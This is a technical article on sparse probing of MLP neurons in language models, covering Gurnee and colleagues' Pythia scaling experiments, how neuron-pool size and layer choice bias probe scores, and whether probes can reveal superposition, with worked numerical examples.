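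Gurnee and colleagues argue that optimal sparse probing addresses this problem. If a solver proves that no other set of $k$ neurons has a lower loss, a poor ranking can't be the reason for a weak score. This is an advantage, but the proof covers only the 50 neurons that pass the filter. It also applies to the training loss rather than F1 on new examples, and only at one strength of the ridge penalty, which often has to be high for the solver to finish. For larger values of $k$, the solver often reached its 60-second limit without a proof. The best subset for a linear classifier also may not be the best for another kind of classifier, so even with a proof, the ranking of neurons depends on the probe.

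It also doesn't establish that the model uses the selected neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested this separately by changing those neurons' values and checking which word the model predicted. For gender in Spanish, they shifted 50 neurons at layer 2 towards their mean values for the other gender. In 37% of cases, the model then produced the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same neurons to zero never had that effect. The class-mean ranking usually worked best for these interventions, although it usually did worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests.

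A sparse probe can also score highly by using a neuron that responds mostly to something else. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran sparse probes for 1,500 two-word phrases, and probes on neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly, the neuron was almost never responding to the phrase. For transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparser features, the selected feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

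### Why neurons are better candidates than stream coordinates

Restricting a probe to a few coordinates makes sense only if individual coordinates mean something. There is reason to expect this of MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, with two neurons, a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45°, we get $(\sqrt2,\,0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The result depends on the axes, so the neurons form a privileged basis. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron is the product of two values, but this product is still computed separately for each neuron.

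The residual stream has no such operation built into its layers' inputs and outputs. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. For any rotation $Q$, we can make the replacements

$$h \to Qh, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}}$$

throughout the model without changing its predictions, provided that the normalisation doesn't depend on the axes either. The new coordinates are completely different, so which of them a sparse probe selects would be a fact about an arbitrary choice of axes.

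*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the coordinate axes in real models are not arbitrary. In a model with a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 that sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features would spread over many coordinates, and no small group would stand out. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the updates to each weight separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis in its stream.

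The residual stream's axes are not entirely arbitrary, but their special role seems to be a side effect of training. Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one. Ranking by mean difference also favors coordinates with extreme values, whether or not they are informative about the label.

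Sparse probes on the residual stream can also penalise wider models. In the earlier Gaussian example with equal noise in every direction, a full probe reaches 97.7% accuracy at both widths. If the useful direction is random with respect to the axes, the best single coordinate gives about 61% accuracy at width 512 but only about 55% at width 4,096. The signal is equally strong in both models, but it is spread over more coordinates in the wider one.

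Gurnee and colleagues directly tested whether the axes defined by individual MLP neurons matter. For 21 compound words, such as "social security", they trained one-neuron probes on early layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They then multiplied the activations by random square matrices and trained one-input probes on the results. The best original neurons were more predictive than the best random mixtures, which is evidence that the axes matter. The test was fairly easy, since the probes only had to distinguish each compound from phrases that shared one of its words.

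### Equal inputs from unequal pools

A $k$-sparse probe has $k$ weights and one constant in every model, so the final refit has the same freedom at every width. The selection step doesn't. We can measure the number of possible selections in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number:

| Selection | Pythia 70M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| One neuron from one layer | 11 bits | 14 bits |
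| Sixteen neurons from one layer | about 132 bits | about 180 bits |
| Neurons in all layers | 12,288 | 524,288 |
| One neuron from the whole model | 13.6 bits | 19 bits |

With sixteen neurons, the larger model offers about $2^{48}$ times as many sets per layer, although both probes have 17 parameters.

Suppose a layer's neurons are independent Gaussian noise and 2,000 examples have random labels. Each neuron's two class means will differ slightly by chance. The largest difference is typically about 3.6 standard errors in a layer of 2,048 neurons and 4.1 in a layer of 16,384. A probe on the neuron with the largest difference has a training accuracy of about 53% in the smaller layer and 54% in the larger one. A probe on the sixteen neurons with the largest differences reaches about 61% and 63%. A probe on all the neurons could fit the random labels perfectly in either layer.

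The wider layer's accidental advantage is small because it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Bertsimas and colleagues similarly prove that, for $d$ independent Gaussian inputs, the number of examples needed to identify the $k$ relevant ones is at most proportional to $k\log(d-k)$. At $k = 16$, this bound is only about 27% higher for 16,384 neurons than for 2,048. The advantage is larger with few examples, and for 200 random labels the two sixteen-neuron probes would differ in training accuracy by roughly 4 points instead of 2.

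Scoring the probe on held-out data removes this advantage, provided that the held-out examples were not used to select the neurons. Selecting neurons on all the data and then cross-validating only the refit would still give a score above chance on pure noise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safer procedure for sparse probes on learned features that repeats both selection and standardisation inside each training fold. The paper also removed test texts that appeared in the training set.

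Choosing the best layer by its test score can also favor models with more layers. Gurnee and colleagues report the highest held-out F1 over all layers, and the smallest Pythia model has 6 layers while the largest has 32. If every probe guesses at random on 500 test examples, half of them positive, and the layers' errors are independent, the best of 6 layers will average about 52.8% accuracy and the best of 32 about 54.6%. Real layers share much of their information, which reduces the gap, as does a larger test set. Choosing the layer on separate validation data removes the gap.

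Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of neurons and layer, estimates how much each model gains from luck. Another check is whether different subsets of the data lead to the same neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected sparse sets from 9,216 activation values in 15 separate runs for each of six text generators. On average, 67% to 76% of the neurons selected by either of two runs were selected by both, compared with less than 1% for random sets. Pure luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. But runs that share training examples would also tend to repeat the same lucky choices, so shuffled labels would give a fairer baseline than random sets.

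A large pool of neurons has another advantage that none of these checks removes. Suppose the activations in two models vary in 100 dimensions, one of which carries the label, and each neuron reads a random direction in that space. The best-aligned of 2,048 neurons will have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the label dimension, and the best of 16,384 about 0.40. The wider layer contains a better neuron, so its probe will also score higher on new data, even though neither model learned to dedicate a neuron to the property. Probing an untrained model of the same width would help reveal this effect.

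The researcher can also equalise the pools by drawing 2,048 of the wider layer's 16,384 neurons at random before selection, and averaging over many draws. However, if only one neuron in the wider layer is dedicated to the property, it will be in the pool just one time in eight. With ten equally good neurons, at least one would be in the pool about 74% of the time. This method therefore measures only how well the best neurons in a random sample of fixed size predict the property. Filtering both layers to their top 1,024 neurons by mean difference doesn't equalise the pools, because the filter already uses the labels to select from each whole layer.

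### Signals spread over many neurons

Sparse probes discard any signal that needs more than $k$ neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons carry equally strong, independent evidence about a label, and a probe on all of them is 97.7% accurate. The best probe on sixteen of them would be only about 60% accurate.

If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, a good sparse probe will use one and ignore the other. This hardly affects the score, but it makes the list of selected neurons incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the selected neurons and repeating the search to find the rest. A simple ranking by mean difference may instead select both neurons, which wastes one of the probe's $k$ inputs.

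Gurnee and colleagues report that sparse probes detected two kinds of property poorly, although probes on many neurons were fairly accurate. One was whether a word has a particular prefix or suffix. They think models don't need dedicated neurons for this because each token's input representation already contains the information.

The other was whether a statement is false. They used CounterFact, a dataset of factual sentences with true and false endings, and thought they might find a dedicated falsehood neuron. Sparse probes did badly, but accuracy kept improving as they added neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer at a $k$ of about 1,024. They think the large probe detects a general pattern of confusion when a sentence ends unexpectedly, rather than a feature for truth or falsehood. However, their initial filter kept only 1,024 neurons, so accuracy may have stopped improving there because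 there were no more neurons to add.

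## Sparse probing of language models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Gurnee and colleagues used $k$-sparse probes to test whether larger language models need fewer neurons to represent a feature of the text. They trained probes on seven Pythia models and lowered $k$ from 256 to 1. On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons, but not for every kind of feature. For some features, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest.

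### The models and the features

All seven models learned from the same text in the same order, for the same number of training steps, so differences between them shouldn't come from the training data. Their depth and width don't grow in step, however:

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
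| Pythia 410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

Each probe predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a document is in French or whether a word is a verb. There are 157 questions in ten categories, although some are opposites, such as whether a person is male and whether a person is female.

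| Category | Features | Average share of positive examples | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 16 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Grammatical dependency | 29 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Morphology, such as verb tense | 22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Natural language of a document | 9 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Programming language of a file | 9 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Source of a document | 9 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Plain text, such as capitals or digits | 11 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
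| Compound words | 21 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| LaTeX, such as being inside a fraction | 14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Facts about people, such as occupation | 17 | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.67 |

The last column shows why raw F1 scores are not comparable between categories. A probe that always predicts positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $p$ of positives, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. Comparing two models on the same category avoids this problem.

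When probing for a document's language, programming language or source, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the whole excerpt. Averaging makes a neuron that responds to French nouns hard to distinguish from one that responds to French in general, so they also recorded the most interesting neurons' activations on every token. For facts about people, they probed only the surname, because a first name often reveals a person's gender.

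### Lowering k from 256 to 1

At each layer, the researchers shrank the probe by adaptive thresholding, starting from the 1,024 neurons that passed their initial filter. For each model, they reported the highest held-out F1 over all layers, averaged over the features in a category. This gives a curve of F1 against $k$ for each model and category.

A model represents a feature more sparsely if a probe gets close to its best score with fewer neurons. A higher score at $k=1$ isn't enough to show this. Suppose probes on a small model reach an F1 of 0.6 with one neuron and 0.8 with 256, while probes on a large model reach 0.7 and 0.9. The feature is easier to read from the large model at both values of $k$, but the extra neurons raise F1 by 0.2 in both models. If probes on the large model instead scored 0.8 at both values, one neuron would be as good as 256, and the large model's representation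 would clearly be sparser.

The random baseline in this experiment is a random projection. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of the whole layer by a random $d \times k$ orthogonal matrix and trained a probe on the $k$ outputs. The random baseline in the comparison of selection methods used $k$ randomly chosen neurons instead.

This choice matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a random projection can lose more signal in a wider layer. In the earlier example with equal noise in every direction, a probe on the full layer is 97.7% accurate. A probe on 16 random projections would be 57.0% accurate if the layer had 2,048 neurons and 52.5% accurate if it had 16,384. If the sparse probe's lead over this baseline grows with model size, the baseline may have become less accurate while the sparse probe's accuracy stayed the same.

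### Which features became sparser

Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people more sparsely. The pattern for parts of speech and compound words stayed much the same at every size, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. For some of the simplest plain-text features, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations.

Features within a category also behaved differently from one another. Tracking the best single neuron for each feature across the seven models showed that some features gained a dedicated neuron at a certain size, many barely changed, and others appeared and disappeared with no clear pattern. A category's average can therefore rise because a few features improved a lot.

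Larger models give a probe more neurons to choose from, which should raise scores in every category. The mixed result is therefore some evidence that the trend is not just an artefact of neuron count. The strongest evidence comes from the plain-text features, whose scores fell as models grew. Compound words are a weaker test because many individual neurons already identified them almost perfectly, leaving little room for improvement.

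### Rarer features and split neurons

Gurnee and colleagues think two processes produce this mixture. The first is described by the quantization model of scaling, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that features have a natural order, based on how much each improves a model's predictions, and that larger models learn more of them. Knowing parts of speech helps even a small model, so features for them would already be present at 70 million parameters. Knowing whether a particular person is a hockey player helps predict far less text, so a neuron for it would appear only in larger models.

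The second process is neuron splitting, in which several specific neurons in a larger model replace one general neuron in a smaller model. In the paper's example, a small model may have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet.

This refinement would lower a sparse probe's score. Suppose the three kinds of capitals are equally common and each has a perfect neuron. A probe on one of these neurons has no false positives but finds only a third of the capitals, so its F1 is 0.5. With two neurons F1 rises to 0.8, and with three it reaches 1. A probe on the small model's single general neuron scores 1, although the larger model has the more detailed representation. The result depends on the researcher's label, since a probe for abbreviations alone would score higher on the larger model.

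Precision and recall can help identify a feature that is split across neurons. A neuron that covers only part of a feature should have high precision and low recall, like one in the 6.9B model that responds to most verbs but not to passive ones. A neuron with a broader role than the label should have low precision and high recall, like another in the same model that responds to every passive verb but also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles.

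The size sweep does not directly support either process. Together they can account for almost any outcome, because a feature that becomes sparser can be explained as newly learned, one that stays the same as learned early, and one that becomes less sparse as having split. To test splitting, Gurnee and colleagues propose predicting a general neuron's value from the sum of a few specific ones, but leave this for future work. A useful test of the quantization model would be to rank features by how much they reduce the loss and check whether dedicated neurons appear in that order.

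The plain-text result also has a simpler possible explanation, which Gurnee and colleagues gave for prefixes and suffixes. A token's input representation already encodes, for example, whether the token contains a digit. If larger models rely more on that representation and dedicate fewer neurons to such features, sparse probes would do worse on those features even if the features did not split.

### Removing the French neuron

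To test whether a model uses a French neuron found by a probe, Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron to zero on every token and measured the model's prediction loss. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70M model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

The effect shrank by a factor of 40, while the number of neurons grew by a factor of 43. If both models spread their processing of French over the same share of their neurons, one neuron's contribution would shrink by about this much. Two models are too few to establish such a rule, but the drop could occur without a change in how sparsely they represent French. If the larger model starts with a lower loss on French, the effect shrank by more than a factor of 40 in absolute terms, because 0.2% of a smaller loss is a smaller amount.

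Redundancy could also explain the drop. A larger model may have several neurons that detect French, in the same layer or elsewhere, so the others can compensate for the loss of one. A one-neuron probe would select the best of them and could score equally well in both models. There is therefore little reason to treat "the French neuron" as the same component at two sizes. A fairer comparison would remove equal shares of each model's neurons, for example one from the 70M model and the 43 most predictive from the 6.9B model. Another useful test would remove neurons until a probe on the rest can no longer identify French.

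The same caution applies to facts about people, one of the two categories that most clearly became sparser as models grew. Gurnee and colleagues removed individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, then prompted the model to state these facts. The removals had very little effect, and the researchers suggest that an earlier part of the model had already computed the fact or that other neurons could take over.

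*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) draws a broader conclusion from these results, citing Gurnee and colleagues for the claim that monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, matter less to the performance of larger models. It builds on *Learning from Emergence* (2023), which proposes that larger models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and tries to improve networks by suppressing such neurons during training. The French neuron is weak evidence for this view, because removing one neuron out of 524,288 reveals little about what all the monosemantic neurons contribute together. *Learning Towards Emergence* also cites the study for the claim that monosemanticity becomes harder to detect with scale, although Gurnee and colleagues found that sparsity increased on average.

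### Depth, width and training

The experiment varies several things at once. Depth tends to grow with width, and taking the best layer favours deeper models, but comparing certain models partly separates these effects. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, so depth can't explain a difference between them. Width can't explain a difference between the 1B and 1.4B models, which are equally wide. If the number of layers drove the results, the 1B model should tend to do worse than the 410M model, which has eight more layers.

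The models also differ in training relative to their size. All seven trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest trained on roughly 100 times as much text per parameter as the largest. This may be why a feature looks sparser in the small model. Probing the earlier training checkpoints that EleutherAI released for every Pythia model could help separate the effect of training from that of size.

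Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that all their models come from one family, Pythia, and that the largest, at 6.9 billion parameters, was less than a tenth the size of the largest models of 2023. They also used an early release of Pythia that EleutherAI has since updated. They doubt that their results are peculiar to Pythia but don't rule it out.

### Counting specialised neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) compared neurons across a much wider range of model sizes without training any probes. It studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so each neuron is either exactly zero or active, and the researchers could record when each one was active.

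They looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron counted if it was active at least 95% of the time that one of its tokens appeared, and if at most five such tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. This is stricter than requiring a high probe score, because the neuron must be inactive on almost everything else in a varied collection of text. Larger models had more of these neurons, with 5,351 in the 66B model. Part of the increase is expected, since larger models have more neurons overall.

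Voita and colleagues also found that larger models had more neurons specialised for two- and three-word sequences, and that the gap between small and large models was wider for these than for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found little change with size for compound words. The two findings are compatible because their probes tested only 21 compounds, all from the thousand most common word pairs, while the OPT study counted neurons specialised for any sequence. A small model could handle the common pairs well and a larger one could add rarer pairs, as the quantization model predicts.

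The OPT models also show the opposite trend in how they encode position. Smaller models had neurons that activated only within certain ranges of positions in the text, while larger models encoded position less explicitly. The 350M model broke the pattern the other OPT models followed in the analysis of token detectors. With only a few models per family, one exception can create or hide a trend.

More than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the 66B model never became active on over 20 million tokens. Such neurons are useless to a sparse probe, so the number of useful candidates may grow more slowly than the width. Pythia uses GELU, which rarely outputs an exact zero, so the figure does not apply directly to Pythia.

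### Sparse probes on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on current models, with $k$ running from 256 to 1 and results broken down by category. The closest is Shabalin and Piotrowski's work from October 2026. They wanted to compare neurons with transcoder features, but they used the same values of $k$ for several sizes of model, so their scores also allow a comparison of size. These are mean AUROC scores for neurons on 113 tasks, including sentiment, factual recall, programming languages and toxicity:

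| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 28 | 6,144 | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 9,728 | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 12,288 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
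| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |

Scores rise with model size in all three families and at every $k$, and the gain is almost as large with sixteen neurons as with one. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, scores rise by 3.9 points with one neuron and 3.5 with sixteen. The corresponding gains are 2.2 and 1.7 points for Gemma, and 2.2 and 1.9 for Llama. If larger models mainly packed the same information into fewer neurons, the gain should shrink faster as $k$ grows. The scores seem more consistent with a general improvement in how well a few neurons predict the label, although the gap between model sizes might still close with hundreds of neurons.

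Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which favours deeper models. This can't explain why AUROC rises by 1.2 points from Qwen 4B to 8B at both $k=1$ and $k=16$, because both models have 36 layers. It may explain part of the difference for Llama, where the larger model has twice as many layers. In a second set of one-neuron scores in the paper, all the scores are lower and Llama gains only 0.9 points. Both sets are averages over 113 tasks, which would hide the differences between categories that were the most interesting part of the Pythia results.

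The paper's test with two-word phrases also included Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many small networks and runs only a few of them for each token. Its routed experts together have about 90,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. The text that most activated the selected neuron contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases for these experts and 0.6% for Qwen 3 4B. Yet Qwen's one-neuron AUROC was higher in five of the six layers probed, so a higher AUROC does not necessarily mean that a neuron is more dedicated to the phrase.

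### Hallucination neurons in three pairs of models

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained $L_1$-penalised probes to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was wrong. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, and compared the selected neurons with the same number of random ones. On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, the selected neurons' lead over random neurons was greater in the larger model of every pair, rising from 14.9 to 18.4 percentage points for Gemma but only from 14.0 to 14.3 for Llama. On NQ-Open, another set of questions, the lead was 0.9 to 2.0 points smaller in the larger model of every pair.

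These probes differ in $k$ because the penalty determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues report that the probes select 0.010% of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B and 0.018% in Gemma 3 27B. That is about 35 neurons in the smaller model and 240 in the larger, so the 27B model's better TriviaQA score may partly reflect its larger probe.

They also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the model went along with false premises, misleading context, unjustified criticism or harmful requests. Compliance rose more steeply in the three smaller models, where the average slope was 3.03, than in the larger ones, where it was 2.40. The direction matches that of the French neuron, but the larger models' slope is only about a fifth lower, and the number of neurons changed also varied between models.

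Such probes also may not select the same neurons each time. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B in three settings. Of the 22 neurons selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with other neurons, and resampling the data changed the selection moderately. When neurons are this strongly correlated, an apparent effect of model size in a study that follows one neuron per model could come partly from which neuron the probe happened to select.

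## Whether sparse probes measure superposition

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Pythia models represent features more sparsely on average. This does not show that larger models rely less on superposition, even if they have enough neurons to give more features one of their own. A sparse probe measures how few neurons a classifier needs to predict one label, while superposition depends on how many features the whole layer represents.

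### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and distributed representations

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading the layer along one feature's direction then also picks up part of the signal from the features whose directions overlap with it, which is called interference.

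Two related terms describe something smaller than a whole layer. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry. A distributed representation is a feature whose direction combines several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these properties need different evidence:

| Property | What a researcher has to examine |
|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | one neuron, on varied inputs |
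| Distributed representation | one feature and the neurons that carry it |
| Superposition | enough features to outnumber the layer's neurons |

If a layer has more features than neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also respond to more than one feature when the layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating the two feature directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

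Superposition also doesn't require distributed representations. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a layer has 100 neurons, and each neuron responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer represents 200 features in 100 dimensions, but each feature uses a single neuron. The model can distinguish a neuron's two features if another part of the model represents whether the text is code or fiction.

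The review adopts a definition of superposition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features' values to a stated accuracy. Without the second condition, any number of directions in a layer could count as features. A few overlapping features in a very wide layer can meet both conditions, so Shi and colleagues separately count the recoverable features per dimension. A value above 1 means that there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

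### Compound words and shared neurons

Suppose a probe on the best single neuron predicts a feature badly, but a probe on three neurons predicts it almost perfectly. Then no neuron in the layer is dedicated to the feature. One explanation is superposition, in which each of the three neurons also helps represent many other features.

Such sharing can be very efficient. A layer of 8,192 neurons, as in Pythia 1B, can represent about 11 million phrases if each phrase is assigned three neurons and no two phrases share more than one. Each neuron then serves about 4,000 phrases. When a phrase appears, its three neurons each produce an activation of 1, for a sum of 3. Any other phrase produces a sum of at most 1 on those neurons, so a threshold of 2 always identifies the right phrase.

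The scheme works because only one phrase is present at a time. If several could occur together, three of them might each activate one neuron of a fourth phrase and make it look present. Exactly one pair of words ends at each position in a text, so Gurnee and colleagues expected to find superposition in how models detect word pairs.

They tested this on the 21 compound words from the size sweep. They chose these from the thousand most common word pairs by removing pairs in which one word strongly predicts the other, then selecting pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For "social security", they used 2,000 excerpts ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in "social" followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in "security" preceded by a different word.

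Many individual neurons separated these examples almost perfectly, but when the researchers recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text, each one responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Someone using the probe alone could therefore have wrongly concluded that compound words have dedicated neurons. One neuron in the 70M model responds to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to a fragment of a phrase beginning "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at the top examples would have missed nearly everything else it responds to.

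For "social security" they show three neurons from the same layer that are all more active on the phrase than on word pairs containing only one of its words. Each neuron also responds to other text, sometimes more strongly than to the phrase, but the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. They give similar examples for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, and believe this was the first demonstration of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

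The three neurons are good evidence of a distributed representation that uses polysemantic neurons, but most of that evidence came from examining the neurons on a wider range of text after the probe had found them. The number of neurons a probe seems to need depends on its negative examples. In the layer with 11 million phrases, a probe on one neuron would be perfect if none of the negative phrases activated that neuron. If the test included all the phrases equally often, only about one in 4,000 of the probe's positive predictions would be correct.

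### Random directions and the bend in the loss

A sparse combination of neurons means little if the neuron axes are arbitrary. Individual neurons outperformed random directions in the comparison described earlier, which suggests that the axes matter. For each of layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best random directions, averaging the results for random directions over five random matrices.

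Usually one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 still had high F1 scores. The researchers think this matches toy models of superposition, in which each feature has a main neuron and a long tail of less important ones.

But the neurons' advantage over random directions isn't evidence for superposition rather than dedicated neurons. A layer with one dedicated neuron for each of the 21 compounds would also beat random directions, probably by more.

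High F1 scores also make it hard to see whether adding neurons helps. The researchers therefore plotted the probe's logistic loss on new examples, because this loss keeps falling as the gap between the classes widens. The loss fell as a power law in $k$, then abruptly stopped improving. They suggest that this bend may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound word. That number could be larger than a classifier needs, because later layers would receive a noisy signal if the weakest response to the right phrase were barely above the strongest response to a wrong one.

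The bend could also come from estimation error in the probe. With limited training examples, each additional neuron adds some error, which at some point cancels the benefit of its signal. Repeating the experiment with more examples would test this, since a bend caused by estimation error should move to a higher $k$. Even a stable bend would not show whether the neurons are shared, because twenty neurons dedicated to different uses of the same phrase could produce a bend at 20.

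### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for superposition in the models' weights, without using probes. Their reasoning starts with a toy problem in which $n$ features must fit into two dimensions. Exactly one feature is active at a time, so the input $x$ has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. A matrix $W$ gives each feature a two-dimensional vector, and the network has to recover the input exactly:

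$$x = \text{ReLU}(WW^\top x + b)$$

They place the $n$ vectors evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$. When one feature is active, its own output is $\alpha^2 + b$ before the ReLU, and its nearest neighbour's is $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n) + b$. The active feature's output has to be 1. The neighbour's has to be no more than 0, so that the ReLU removes it. Setting it to exactly 0 gives

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

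With more features, the vectors are closer together in angle, so they have to be longer to keep the outputs apart. The bias has to become more negative to cancel the stronger interference:

| Features in two dimensions | Length of each vector | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

To look for the large input weights and strongly negative biases that the toy problem predicts, the researchers multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias in all seven Pythia models. The early layers stood out for showing this pattern, and the researchers infer that the first quarter of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

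They call this evidence suggestive and acknowledge that other factors could produce the same weights. The toy problem also has one output neuron for every feature, so it describes how to store features in a narrow space, such as the residual stream, and only indirectly how to compute them with fewer neurons than features.

Phrase detection could produce negative biases even without superposition. Suppose $x$ is 1 when the previous word is "social" and $y$ is 1 when the current word is "security". A dedicated neuron can detect the phrase by computing $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, which is positive only if both words are present. Without the negative bias, the neuron would also activate for either word alone. If early layers specialise in detecting phrases, their biases may be negative for this reason.

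### Unions and conjunctions

A feature that needs several neurons may have several parts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can't easily distinguish this from superposition.

A layer might have no neuron for athletes in general but have three neurons that each perfectly detect one of three equally common kinds of athlete. The label "athlete" is then the union of the three kinds, and F1 rises from 0.5 with one neuron to 1 with three, as it did for the neurons that each detected some of the capital letters.

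A conjunction gives a similar curve. Suppose a layer has one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer, and in the probing dataset each property is independent and holds for half the people. One person in eight is a living female soccer player. A probe on any one of the neurons finds all of them but is right only a quarter of the time, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

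With two neurons, half of the positive predictions are right and F1 rises to 0.67, and with three neurons F1 reaches 1. Every neuron in this example is dedicated to a single property, and there is no superposition.

Three polysemantic neurons can produce exactly the same scores. Suppose eight unrelated phrases are equally common and never occur together. The target phrase activates all three neurons, and each of the others activates a different combination, with one activating none. Each neuron then responds to four of the eight phrases, so a probe on one neuron has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, as in the soccer example. This layer is in superposition because it represents seven phrases with three neurons.

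| Arrangement | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 2 neurons | F1 with 3 neurons | Neurons active on a positive example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Conjunction | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Shared neurons | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3 |

The last column shows that checking which neurons are active together can identify the union, since each athlete activates just one neuron, but can't distinguish the conjunction from the shared neurons. Those two cases differ in what the inputs mean, but the eight combinations of alive, female and soccer player produce the same eight activation patterns as the eight phrases, in the same proportions and with the same labels. No probe or statistic computed from these activations and labels could tell the two apart.

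The compound-word study partly avoids both alternatives. All the neurons it identified had higher recall than precision, whereas a union would give the opposite. The negative examples also contained one word of each phrase, so a neuron that detected only "security" would have scored badly. This makes a simple conjunction of a "social" neuron and a "security" neuron unlikely.

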